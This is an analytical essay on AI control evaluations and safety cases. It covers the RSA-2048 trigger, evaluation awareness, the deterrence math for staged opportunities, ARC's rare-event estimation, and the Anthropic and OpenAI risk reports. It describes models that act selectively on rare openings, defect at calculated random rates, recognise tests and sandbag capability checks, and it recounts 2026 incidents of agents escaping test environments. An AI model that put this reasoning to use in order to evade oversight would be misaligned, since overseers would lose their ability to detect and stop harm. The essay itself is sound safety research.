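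The danger is fairly small when the failure is a harmful answer that stays in the laboratory's files. It is greater for agents because they take actions, and the incidents of 2026 showed that a test environment may not be closed even when its designers believe it is. Suppose that one high-access attack in 10,000 escapes the test environment. A proportional suite with 2 such attacks has a 0.02% chance of an escape, while an even split with 1,000 has almost a 10% chance. Methods that use an unsafe version of the model add another risk, since someone could steal that version or run it in the wrong place.

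A laboratory can limit these risks by running the most dangerous tests in small batches. If 10 of the first 20 high-access attacks succeed, the laboratory already has good reason to tighten the permissions before running the other 980.

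## Opportunities that cannot be staged in a test

Upsampling only helps with situations that evaluators can create. Paul Christiano gave an extreme example of one they can't. A model might behave well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows those primes, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that someone will probably publish them one day, so the model could pass every test and still misbehave in deployment.

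The example works because checking factors is much easier than finding them. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication. In 2020, researchers needed about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number of the same kind, and RSA-2048 would take roughly a hundred billion times as much. So evaluators couldn't write the input that makes the model misbehave, even if they understood the model completely.

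### Ordinary situations with the same problem

The same difficulty arises with any condition that is easier to recognise than to produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the date as an example. An evaluator can set a test machine's clock forward by several years, but the news, software versions and search results would also have to match the new date. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that predicts some feature of the future from obscure sociological principles and waits for it to appear.

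Real authority is also hard to stage, for a more practical reason: a faithful test would put something valuable at risk.

| Situation | Why a test can't reproduce it | Can the laboratory prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048 | Nobody knows them | No |
| A financial crisis begins | Nobody can fake the whole world's response | No |
| An agent can delete the only copy of some data | The test would risk the data | Yes, by keeping another copy |
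| An agent can make payments that no one can reverse | The test would risk the money | Yes, by delaying payments |

The first two situations might change whether a model tries to attack, but they don't make an episode easier to exploit. A control evaluation can therefore largely ignore them, because its red team attacks without waiting for a signal. Safeguards that stop 99% of attacks in ordinary episodes would still stop 99% if the factors of RSA-2048 appeared in those episodes.

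Timing could be a problem, though, because many copies of the model might see the news on the same day. A laboratory that runs 4 million episodes a month runs about 130,000 a day. If 1% of those contained the factors, there would be about 1,300 attempts, and 13 would succeed unless the laboratory stopped the agents first. Evaluators can stage these simultaneous attempts with many red-team agents to test whether monitors and human reviewers can keep up.

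The last two situations do raise exploitability, so a control evaluation can't ignore them. Evaluators can let the red team test its attack on a copy of the system. They can also block an irreversible command just before it takes effect and record that the agent sent it. The result depends on how closely the copy matches the real system, and it doesn't show whether the deployed model would have sent the command if it had doubted that the authority was real.

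### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes many more situations impossible to stage. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is confident that it is not in a test. If it can recognise tests reliably, evaluators can't give it that confidence, because anything they show it is a test. The chart job with leftover permissions would then be as hard to stage as an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, even if the evaluators copied every file.

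In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano asserts that AI systems are already "fully aware that they are being evaluated". He gives no figures, and the evidence is mixed. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack implies awareness, since agents that try to understand a scorer must believe that something is scoring them. But Phuong and colleagues found no concerning level of situational awareness, and Anthropic's models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

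What matters for a test is how often the model suspects a test in each setting. Suppose evaluators stage 200 opportunities like the chart job for the model itself, without a red team, and it takes none of them. By the rule of three, it would take at most 1.5% of such staged opportunities. Let t be the share of staged opportunities that it recognises as tests, and f the share of real ones that it mistakes for tests. If it never acts when it suspects a test, and otherwise acts equally often in both settings, then

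rate in real opportunities = rate in staged opportunities × (1 − f)/(1 − t).

The same 200 clean results can therefore be quite informative or nearly worthless:

| Staged opportunities recognised (t) | Real ones mistaken for tests (f) | Upper bound on the rate in real opportunities | Attempts this allows in 20 real opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 80% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
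| 98% | 80% | 15% | 3 |
| 99% | 5% | 95% | 19 |

When GPT-5.2 classified them, OpenAI's traditional tests looked roughly like the last row and its replayed conversations looked like the first. But those replays were mostly ordinary chats. To estimate f for rare opportunities, a laboratory would have to search its logs for real episodes with unusual permissions, of which there may be very few, and check whether the model mistakes them for tests.

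### Opportunities that look too good to be true

A trivial job that comes with permission to change every file in the laboratory looks like a trap. In a test, a suspicious model might not use the permissions for that reason, and the evaluators would learn little about its aims. But the real chart job also looks like a trap, so the model might hold back there for the same reason.

The two effects cancel if the staged and real opportunities look identical to the model and it has the same reasons to act in each. In the second row of the table, the model suspects 80% of the opportunities in both settings, and the test still predicts its behaviour correctly. Evaluators therefore need the model to be equally unsure in both settings, but they don't need to convince it that a test is real.

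In that situation, staged opportunities can also work as a deterrent. Suppose that deployment contains the usual 20 real opportunities, in which attacks succeed 90% of the time, and the laboratory mixes in T staged ones that look the same. An attack on any one of them causes real harm with probability

0.9 × 20/(20 + T).

A model that acts only when an opportunity has more than a 10% chance of being real will hold back once there are more than 160 staged opportunities. The laboratory needs 1,780 to deter a model that would act on a 1% chance, and about 18 million to deter one that would act on a one-in-a-million chance. Carlsmith's paperclip maximiser might act even on a one-in-a-million chance, because it values success so highly.

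*Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes the general idea of keeping an agent unsure whether it is in training or deployment, so that it must either behave acceptably or misbehave at random. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works out how often a model would choose to misbehave at random. The model gains if it misbehaves at least once in n deployment episodes, but only if it first gets through m tests without misbehaving. If it acts with probability r each time, its chance of managing both is

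(1 − r)^m × [1 − (1 − r)^n],

which is highest when (1 − r)^n = m/(m + n).

For 2,000 tests and 2 million episodes, the best r is about 1 in 290,000. The model would then pass all the tests 99.3% of the time and almost certainly misbehave in deployment, about seven times on average. These attempts would fall mostly in ordinary episodes, where each has a 1% chance of success, so there is about a 93% chance that all seven would fail. Because the model is uncertain, it makes its attempts at random rather than selectively, and a control evaluation measures the risk from random attempts fairly well.

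This only works if the suite contains staged opportunities. Otherwise, the model can act whenever it sees unusually wide permissions without risking being caught in the test, even if it can't tell ordinary tests from ordinary work.

The effects stop cancelling when the model can tell the two settings apart even slightly. In the third row of the table, it recognises 98% of staged opportunities and wrongly suspects 80% of real ones. It is usually suspicious in both settings, but it takes 20% of real opportunities to be genuine and only 2% of staged ones, so it acts ten times as often in the real setting. The model could tell the settings apart by a single detail that the evaluators forgot to copy, or by a check that works only on live systems.

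A model's behavior in a test may also not predict its behavior in a real opportunity if its reasons to act differ. The model might accept a risk that it refused in the test if the real opportunity offers far more, such as control of the laboratory's whole computing cluster instead of one shared folder. Deterrence can also weaken if the laboratory stops staging opportunities and later models learn this, perhaps from published reports.

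The incidents of 2026 complicate this further, because believing that everything was simulated gave those models a reason to continue. Making a deployment look more like a test may restrain a model with a hidden plan but make a model without one more careless. Clearly instructing models to treat every system as real might reduce that carelessness, although Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attacks even after it recognised that the target was real.

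### Estimating risk from a model's internal workings

If no test can produce the situation, another option is to study the model's computation directly. The Alignment Research Center has proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. In its notation, M is the model, M(x) is the action it suggests for input x, and C is a detector that gives 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 if not. The group defines a catastrophe as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. The aim is to estimate

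P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a distribution D.

Developers currently try to reduce this probability with adversarial training, in which a red team searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer cause it. The Alignment Research Center explains that users may still find inputs the red team missed, especially if they search harder. A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being trained.

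But a red team may find nothing even when failure is possible. If a deceptive model misjudges its situation and acts too early on one in a trillion inputs, no search will find the failure. A good estimate of the failure's probability could still reveal the deception. Catastrophic actions are usually too complicated to happen by accident, so a harmless model would take them far less often than that. The estimate can therefore be rough, as long as it can distinguish one in a trillion from practically never.

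Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how the probability of a rare catastrophe might be estimated without direct sampling. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. If each holds once in a million inputs, the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing all three together would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but sampling each condition separately would take only about 3 million in total. If the conditions were not independent and one hidden cause could trigger all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

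#### Following a distribution through the network

The group's first detailed approach works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Describe the inputs with a simple distribution, such as a multivariate bell curve, which records the average of each value and how the values vary together.
2. Calculate what the first layer would do to that distribution, and fit another simple distribution to the result.
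3. Repeat this for every layer of the model and then of the detector, which is also a neural network.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The layer-by-layer method never requires a catastrophic input, but its simple distributions can lose the information that matters. The Alignment Research Center describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers match, which they always do. Because the method does not record how the first answer was computed, it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance that the network outputs 1.

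Another version describes the internal values as a sum of independent features, which a program learns from the model. But a program designed to describe typical behaviour is unlikely to learn a feature that matters only in a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center listed this as a major open question in 2024, and said its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments. Wu and Hilton's tests on small language models, described earlier, had the same result.

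#### Results since 2025

According to the summary of a talk called *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks. It also adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. This conjecture concerns "mechanistic" estimates, which deduce a network's average output from its structure. It holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network's own list of weights, from which such an estimate can do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing time. If sampling uses k runs, the squared error should be no more than

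(variance of the output)/k.

An algorithm would use the explanation, so people wouldn't have to understand it, and it could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. The Alignment Research Center expects a method that matches sampling in the worst case to do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows this for one kind of network, multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs, which are among the simplest neural networks. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

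The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. With about the same amount of arithmetic as N random samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. Our laboratory would learn almost nothing from 2,000 samples about an event that happens once in 200,000 episodes, but a method with this accuracy would estimate its probability well.

No such method exists for a deployed model. The experiments used untrained networks, and the method depends on their weights being random because training can create complicated relationships that it doesn't track. The programs also often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised them. By late 2025, the group had reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but had not solved the problem.

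Christiano considers it very likely that good explanations of trained networks exist. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives less than even odds that finding them is practical, and about a 10% chance that the group will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

#### The input distribution is still missing

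Even a perfect estimate would not necessarily solve the RSA-2048 example, because the estimate depends on D. If D consists of random text, the chance that it contains the right factors is practically zero. A method could correctly report almost no risk on D, but that estimate would be badly wrong if someone had published the factors. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this and hopes to build estimates that use all the information the model has about the inputs it will receive, but it has no working method for doing so.

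Christiano's earlier proposal, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops, is to let the red team describe a situation instead of producing it. The evaluators then estimate

P(the situation occurs in deployment) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it occurs).

If there were a 5% chance that someone would publish the factors during deployment, and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the risk would be 4.5%. The 5% is an ordinary forecast, but the 90% has to come from inspecting the model, since no one can run it on the real input. Inspection is made somewhat easier by the fact that a condition the model can't detect shouldn't affect its behaviour, so inspectors can concentrate on conditions it could detect.

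For a control evaluation, this would address whether the model would attack at all, which a red team leaves out. But it would still need a detector that recognises the harm. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted model as the detector, with extra time and the ability to question the stronger one. If the weaker model can never recognise some harmful actions, and the stronger model can identify which ones, the estimated risk could be close to zero while the real risk is high.

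### Bounding what the model can do

Perhaps a laboratory doesn't need to stage the exact situation if it can show that the model lacks an ability any serious attack would require. A model that can't write working malware in an open test can't write it during a financial crisis either. Realism matters much less in such a test, because evaluators can tell the model it is being tested and give it every advantage.

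This reply works for harms that are difficult in every situation, but rare opportunities are dangerous because they make harm easier. Suppose an attack normally takes five steps, and the model succeeds at each 30% of the time. It completes the whole attack in about 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If leftover permissions make four of the steps unnecessary, it succeeds 30% of the time, more than 120 times as often, even though its abilities haven't changed. A test of the whole attack would have produced the reassuring 0.24% figure, which did not apply to the chart job.

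Evaluators can avoid this mistake by testing each step separately and looking for one that no opportunity can remove. If every route to a particular harm requires the model to design a working biological agent, and it can't do that even with help, wide permissions won't enable it to cause that harm. Deleting other people's data involves no such step, because a model with the right permissions can do it with a single command.

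A laboratory might instead try to establish an upper bound on the model's ability to recognise real opportunities. Anthropic tried something similar when it tested Mythos Preview and found that the model could not reliably choose which side tasks it would complete. Such a bound could be useful evidence when the model has to judge many subtle clues to tell whether an opportunity is genuine. It is useless for the RSA-2048 trigger, which takes one multiplication to check, and not much better when the only clue is a list of permissions that the agent can read.

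The test also shows what the model can't do only if the model tries its best. Evaluators can give it many attempts, better tools, and training on similar tasks, all of which make deliberate failure harder to sustain. If the model still held back, and its true success rate at each step were 60% instead of the measured 30%, the five-step attack would succeed 7.8% of the time, 32 times the rate implied by the test. The laboratory would also have to repeat the tests whenever it gave its agents a new tool, because the tool might let the model do something it could not do alone.

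## What a safety case can claim when some situations were never tested

A developer has to decide whether to deploy its agents before it has tested every situation they will meet. Some developers now set out their reasons in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough, including for use inside the company.

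### The argument step by step

For the laboratory in the running example, a safety case needs five parts:

1. what the agents may do, and what they can access while doing it;
2. how many episodes the case covers;
3. for each kind of situation the evaluators tested, an upper bound on how often an attack would succeed;
4. an allowance for the kinds they did not test;
5. the conditions under which the case lapses, so that deployment stops until someone has written a new one.

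The second, third and fourth parts together limit the number of openings in the deployment:

expected openings ≤ Σ Nₖbₖ + U × u.

Here Nₖ is the number of episodes of tested kind k, and bₖ is the upper bound for that kind. U is the number of episodes of untested kinds, and u is the share of those in which an attack would succeed.

Suppose the red team has attacked 1,000 high-access jobs and the safeguards stopped every attack. The laboratory might fill in its case like this:

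| Part of the case | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work and access | Research engineering, with one folder per job and wider access in 0.1% of jobs | The laboratory's decision |
| Number of episodes | 2 million | The laboratory's decision |
| High-access jobs | At most 6 openings in 2,000 jobs | Measured |
| Ordinary jobs | No openings for serious harm | Engineers' analysis of the permissions software |
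| Untested kinds of job | At most 80 openings in 80,000 jobs | An estimate multiplied by a judgement |
| Lapse | After 2 million episodes, or on any new model, tool or permission | The laboratory's decision |

The limit is 86 openings. Only 6 of these come from the tests, and even that figure assumes that the red team attacks about as well as the model could. The other 80 come from assuming that an attack would succeed in one in 1,000 of the 80,000 jobs, which is a judgement that no test supports. The figure of 80,000 is roughly the upper end of the Good–Turing estimate for jobs of types missing from a random sample of past work.

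Confidence also falls when a safety case adds up many measured bounds. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a case relies on 20 such bounds and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too low could reach 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the laboratory needs 99.75% confidence in each, which doubles every bound from 3/m to 6/m.

In fact, this deployment contains 20 chart jobs with leftover permissions. The laboratory sorts jobs by the permissions they are supposed to have, so it counts these as ordinary jobs and allows for no openings in them. Attacks on the 20 jobs would succeed 18 times on average. The limit of 86 is still high enough, but only because the laboratory happened to make a generous allowance for other jobs. If it had assumed one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the limit would have been 14, which is below the 18 successes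 expected from these jobs.

The risk under a limit of 86 openings depends on how the model chooses when to attempt harm. A model that attempts harm at random, once in 100,000 episodes, would make about 20 attempts in the deployment, with less than a one in 1,000 chance that any of them falls on one of the 86 openings. A selective model would look for the openings and need only one. To be 95% sure that the deployment contains none, the laboratory would have to lower the limit from 86 to about 0.05. Otherwise, its safety case must depend on the model being very unlikely to be selective, and a control evaluation gives no evidence about that.

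### Whether the allowance can be a number

People who favour a number for untested situations argue that pessimistic assumptions can make an upper bound credible even when nobody knows the true value. The conservative Bayesian inference of Zhao and colleagues, for example, uses the least favourable prior that fits what an assessor can justify. The laboratory could similarly assume that its untested jobs are as exploitable as the worst kind of job it has tested. If attacks on that kind succeeded half the time, the allowance would be 40,000 openings. Few reviewers would call this too low, but it is far too high to be useful. Anyone who wants a smaller allowance has to defend a less pessimistic assumption, and reviewers at least have a definite number to dispute.

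The opposing view is that no evidence constrains the number. Even the count of untested jobs depends on how the evaluators define a type of job, and a clean test run is no evidence about jobs unlike any in the test. OpenAI concedes part of this in its September 2026 proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

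Anthropic had an example of this problem in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, so even cautious estimates of the risks it listed would have left this one out. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it inferred "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and allowed for them on a verbal scale by changing its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

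A compromise is to cap the reliability that assessors may assume, as the British nuclear guidelines mentioned earlier do. A cap of one failure in 10,000 would give 200 openings in 2 million episodes. But nuclear assessors could draw on long experience with conventional software, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents from which to judge where the cap should be.

The objection to a number seems decisive for unmodelled opportunities, but not for unsampled ones, because a random sample does limit how common those can be. For unmodelled opportunities, the laboratory can at least show the results of different assumptions. If the rate among untested jobs is one in 10,000, one in 1,000 or one in 100, the limit is 14, 86 or 806 openings. With the random model, the chance of any harm stays below 1% in all three cases. A selective model needs only one opening, and all three limits allow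 far more than that. The choice of rate therefore changes neither conclusion, though it could in a deployment where the plausible limits ranged from a hundredth of an opening to ten.

### Removing opportunities instead of testing them

A laboratory can also make an opportunity impossible. If all permissions expire at the end of a session, a storage migration can't leave any behind for the chart job to use. Unlike test writers, the engineers who introduce this rule don't need to know that migrations cause the problem. But the rule protects only against harms that require the expired permissions.

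If the laboratory can't remove a permission, it may be able to make its use reversible. Suppose an agent needs to delete files, and the storage system keeps every deleted file for a day. If reviewers catch 95% of harmful deletions within the day, an exploitability of 90% falls to 4.5%. This doesn't work for harms such as leaks, which the laboratory has to prevent because nobody can recall secret information once it has left the company.

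Developers of self-driving cars use similar limits. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its developers intend it to drive itself, for example certain streets in daylight and dry weather. The safety argument only has to cover those conditions, so a car that never drives itself in snow needs no test miles in snow. But a highly automated car has to detect when it is leaving its domain and then stop safely or hand over to a person.

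The comparison suggests that the first part of the laboratory's case should specify the permissions a job may have as well as its task. "Agents fix charts" is too vague, because it includes the chart jobs with leftover permissions. "Agents fix charts with access to one folder" excludes them, provided that software checks each job's permissions against that limit before the job starts. This makes the laboratory's task easier than a car developer's in one respect, since the laboratory can refuse to start a job but the developer can't prevent snow. The laboratory's task is harder in another respect, because a selective model would act precisely where the laboratory had drawn a limit badly, whereas snow doesn't fall mainly on the cars with the worst sensors.

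Limits make agents less useful, and how much less depends heavily on how precisely the laboratory can draw them. Suppose a person has to approve each of the 2,000 high-access jobs, at five minutes each. That takes about 170 hours over a two-week deployment, or the full-time work of two people. If the laboratory instead used a cruder rule that flagged any unusual-looking job, and 1% of all jobs looked unusual, approving those 20,000 jobs would take about 21 people. They would see almost nothing but harmless requests and might soon stop reading them carefully. Banning high access altogether would block only 0.1% of jobs, but those probably include some of the most valuable ones, such as the storage migration.

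OpenAI has accepted drawbacks of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, it tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow model releases.

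A claimed limit on a system's behavior can also be false, as when the 2026 test environments turned out to be open to the internet. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests are easier to interpret than a test of every possible job because they check one boundary that all the jobs share. But they can't show that the boundary will withstand an approach none of the models tries.

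### Widening deployment in stages

Many developers start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI moves a model from isolated research to use by employees and then to outside customers, and requires a safety review before each step. It took a similar approach to training in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

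Starting with a small deployment limits how much harm can occur before anyone reacts. It also produces a record of good behaviour, which looks like evidence that the model is safe to use more widely. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a harmful model would have produced the same record.

Take a selective model that acts at every rare opportunity, and suppose that an opportunity comes once in 100,000 episodes. If someone notices every harmful act, the record of n episodes stays clean only if they contain no opportunity. The chance of this is about

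e^(−n/100,000).

A model with no harmful tendencies always produces a clean record. By Bayes' rule, a clean record therefore multiplies the odds that the model is selective rather than harmless by the probability that a selective model would produce such a record. For 20,000 episodes that probability is 0.82, so the odds fall by only 18%. If the laboratory initially thought its model had a 5% chance of being selective, it should now think the chance is 4.1%.

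The evidence is weaker still if some harmful acts go unnoticed. If people notice only a share q of them, the factor becomes e^(−qn/100,000):

| Clean episodes | Fall in the odds if every act is noticed | Fall in the odds if one act in ten is noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18% | 2% |
| 200,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 2 million | almost 100% | 86% |

The last column could be realistic for the chart job. Attacks there succeed 90% of the time, so if the laboratory notices only the attacks it blocks, it notices one in ten. The same column applies if the model uses only one opportunity in ten, or if opportunities are ten times rarer than the laboratory thinks. The laboratory has no frequency estimate for an unmodelled opportunity, so it can't say which column applies.

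A clean record is much stronger evidence against a model that attempts harm at random than against a selective one. Assume that a model of the first kind also makes one attempt per 100,000 episodes, that the safeguards block 99% of its attempts, and that the laboratory notices the blocked ones. Then 200,000 clean episodes reduce the odds that the model is of this kind by 86%, but reduce the odds that it is a selective model whose successes go unnoticed by only 18%.

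There is an 82% chance that the 20,000 episodes in the first stage contain no opportunity like the chart job, so a selective model would probably do no harm in that stage and reveal nothing. Early stages also tend to have narrow permissions and careful users. If the laboratory then widens access as well as increasing the number of episodes, it will be relying on a clean record from situations in which the model had little to exploit.

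A laboratory can learn more from these stages by recording the situations as well as the model's behaviour. There is an 86% chance that 200,000 episodes include at least one chart job with leftover permissions. If the logs list each job's permissions, an engineer could find that job even if the agent only fixed the date format. The laboratory could then remove the opportunity before the next stage, whatever the model's aims.

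### What OpenAI's proposal covers

In its September proposal, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning has a model practise tasks and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover this training but not deployment inside or outside the company.

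Two of the guidelines are relevant to untested situations. 卜's report for a Chinese business news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a "dissent report", in which someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. A dissenter who knows about storage migrations could well raise the problem of leftover permissions, but one with the same background as the people who wrote the safety case might not.

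Under the other guideline, a safety case can lapse. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security hole, the company has to start its plan for pausing every affected run. Treating a safety case as provisional is sensible when some situations remain unknown, but this guideline works only once someone has found the problem. The monitoring should also reportedly be sensitive enough to catch known kinds of misbehaviour, which leaves open how well it would catch new ones. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds beyond which a run can't go ahead.

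By November, OpenAI had built some of this into its systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that checks whether each research job may continue to use a model. Researchers must link every job that involves agents to an approved safety case. Once a person or monitor triggers a stop, the model can produce output for that job for at most 35 more seconds. A laboratory with such a system could stop all the work under a lapsed case almost at once. But an agent can delete files in 35 seconds, so it would still matter whether its actions could be reversed.

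OpenAI's November account also covers deployment. The company addresses gaps in testing by using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. It also monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These measures should help with some situations that nobody foresaw, though not with an unusual episode that defeats several layers at once.

### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

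Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to a full safety case. The company divides its argument on misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as undermining safety research or planting code to help a later model. It argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats. A claim headed "Threat modeling is sufficient" directly addresses untested situations, stating that the risk from pathways missing from the list is low.

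That claim rests mainly on Anthropic having looked carefully for other pathways and found none that worried it more. This is a judgement, much like the one-in-1,000 figure in the running example. Even a complete list of pathways would not be a complete list of opportunities. An agent that used the chart job's leftover permissions to alter safety research would be following a pathway on Anthropic's list, but in a situation that nobody had anticipated. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in the report, saying that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

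The August report covers models up to 15 July 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5. In an outside review of a pilot version of these reports in October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR (2025) thought this would also be true of other models within the report's stated scope. A stated scope lets reviewers tell when an argument no longer applies, but limiting which models a report covers does not necessarily limit the jobs those models do.

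A clean record can influence an outside judgement. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers said they would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is useful evidence against frequent misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against selective misbehaviour, especially by a model whose best opportunities exist only inside Anthropic, where agents have permissions that no customer can give them.

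In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any major field. A clean record is more informative here than it is for a tendency that appears once in 100,000 episodes, because ordinary use would probably reveal that a model could automate a field of research but might not reveal such a rare tendency.

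METR's assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary by thezvi, says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

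Reviewers who see only a written argument can check its logic and point out missing pathways, but they can't discover that some chart jobs have the wrong permissions, because only the company's logs show this. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future work, now that Anthropic has promised some outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first is Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. Tom's Guide notes that the arrangement is voluntary and that the companies still have considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate.
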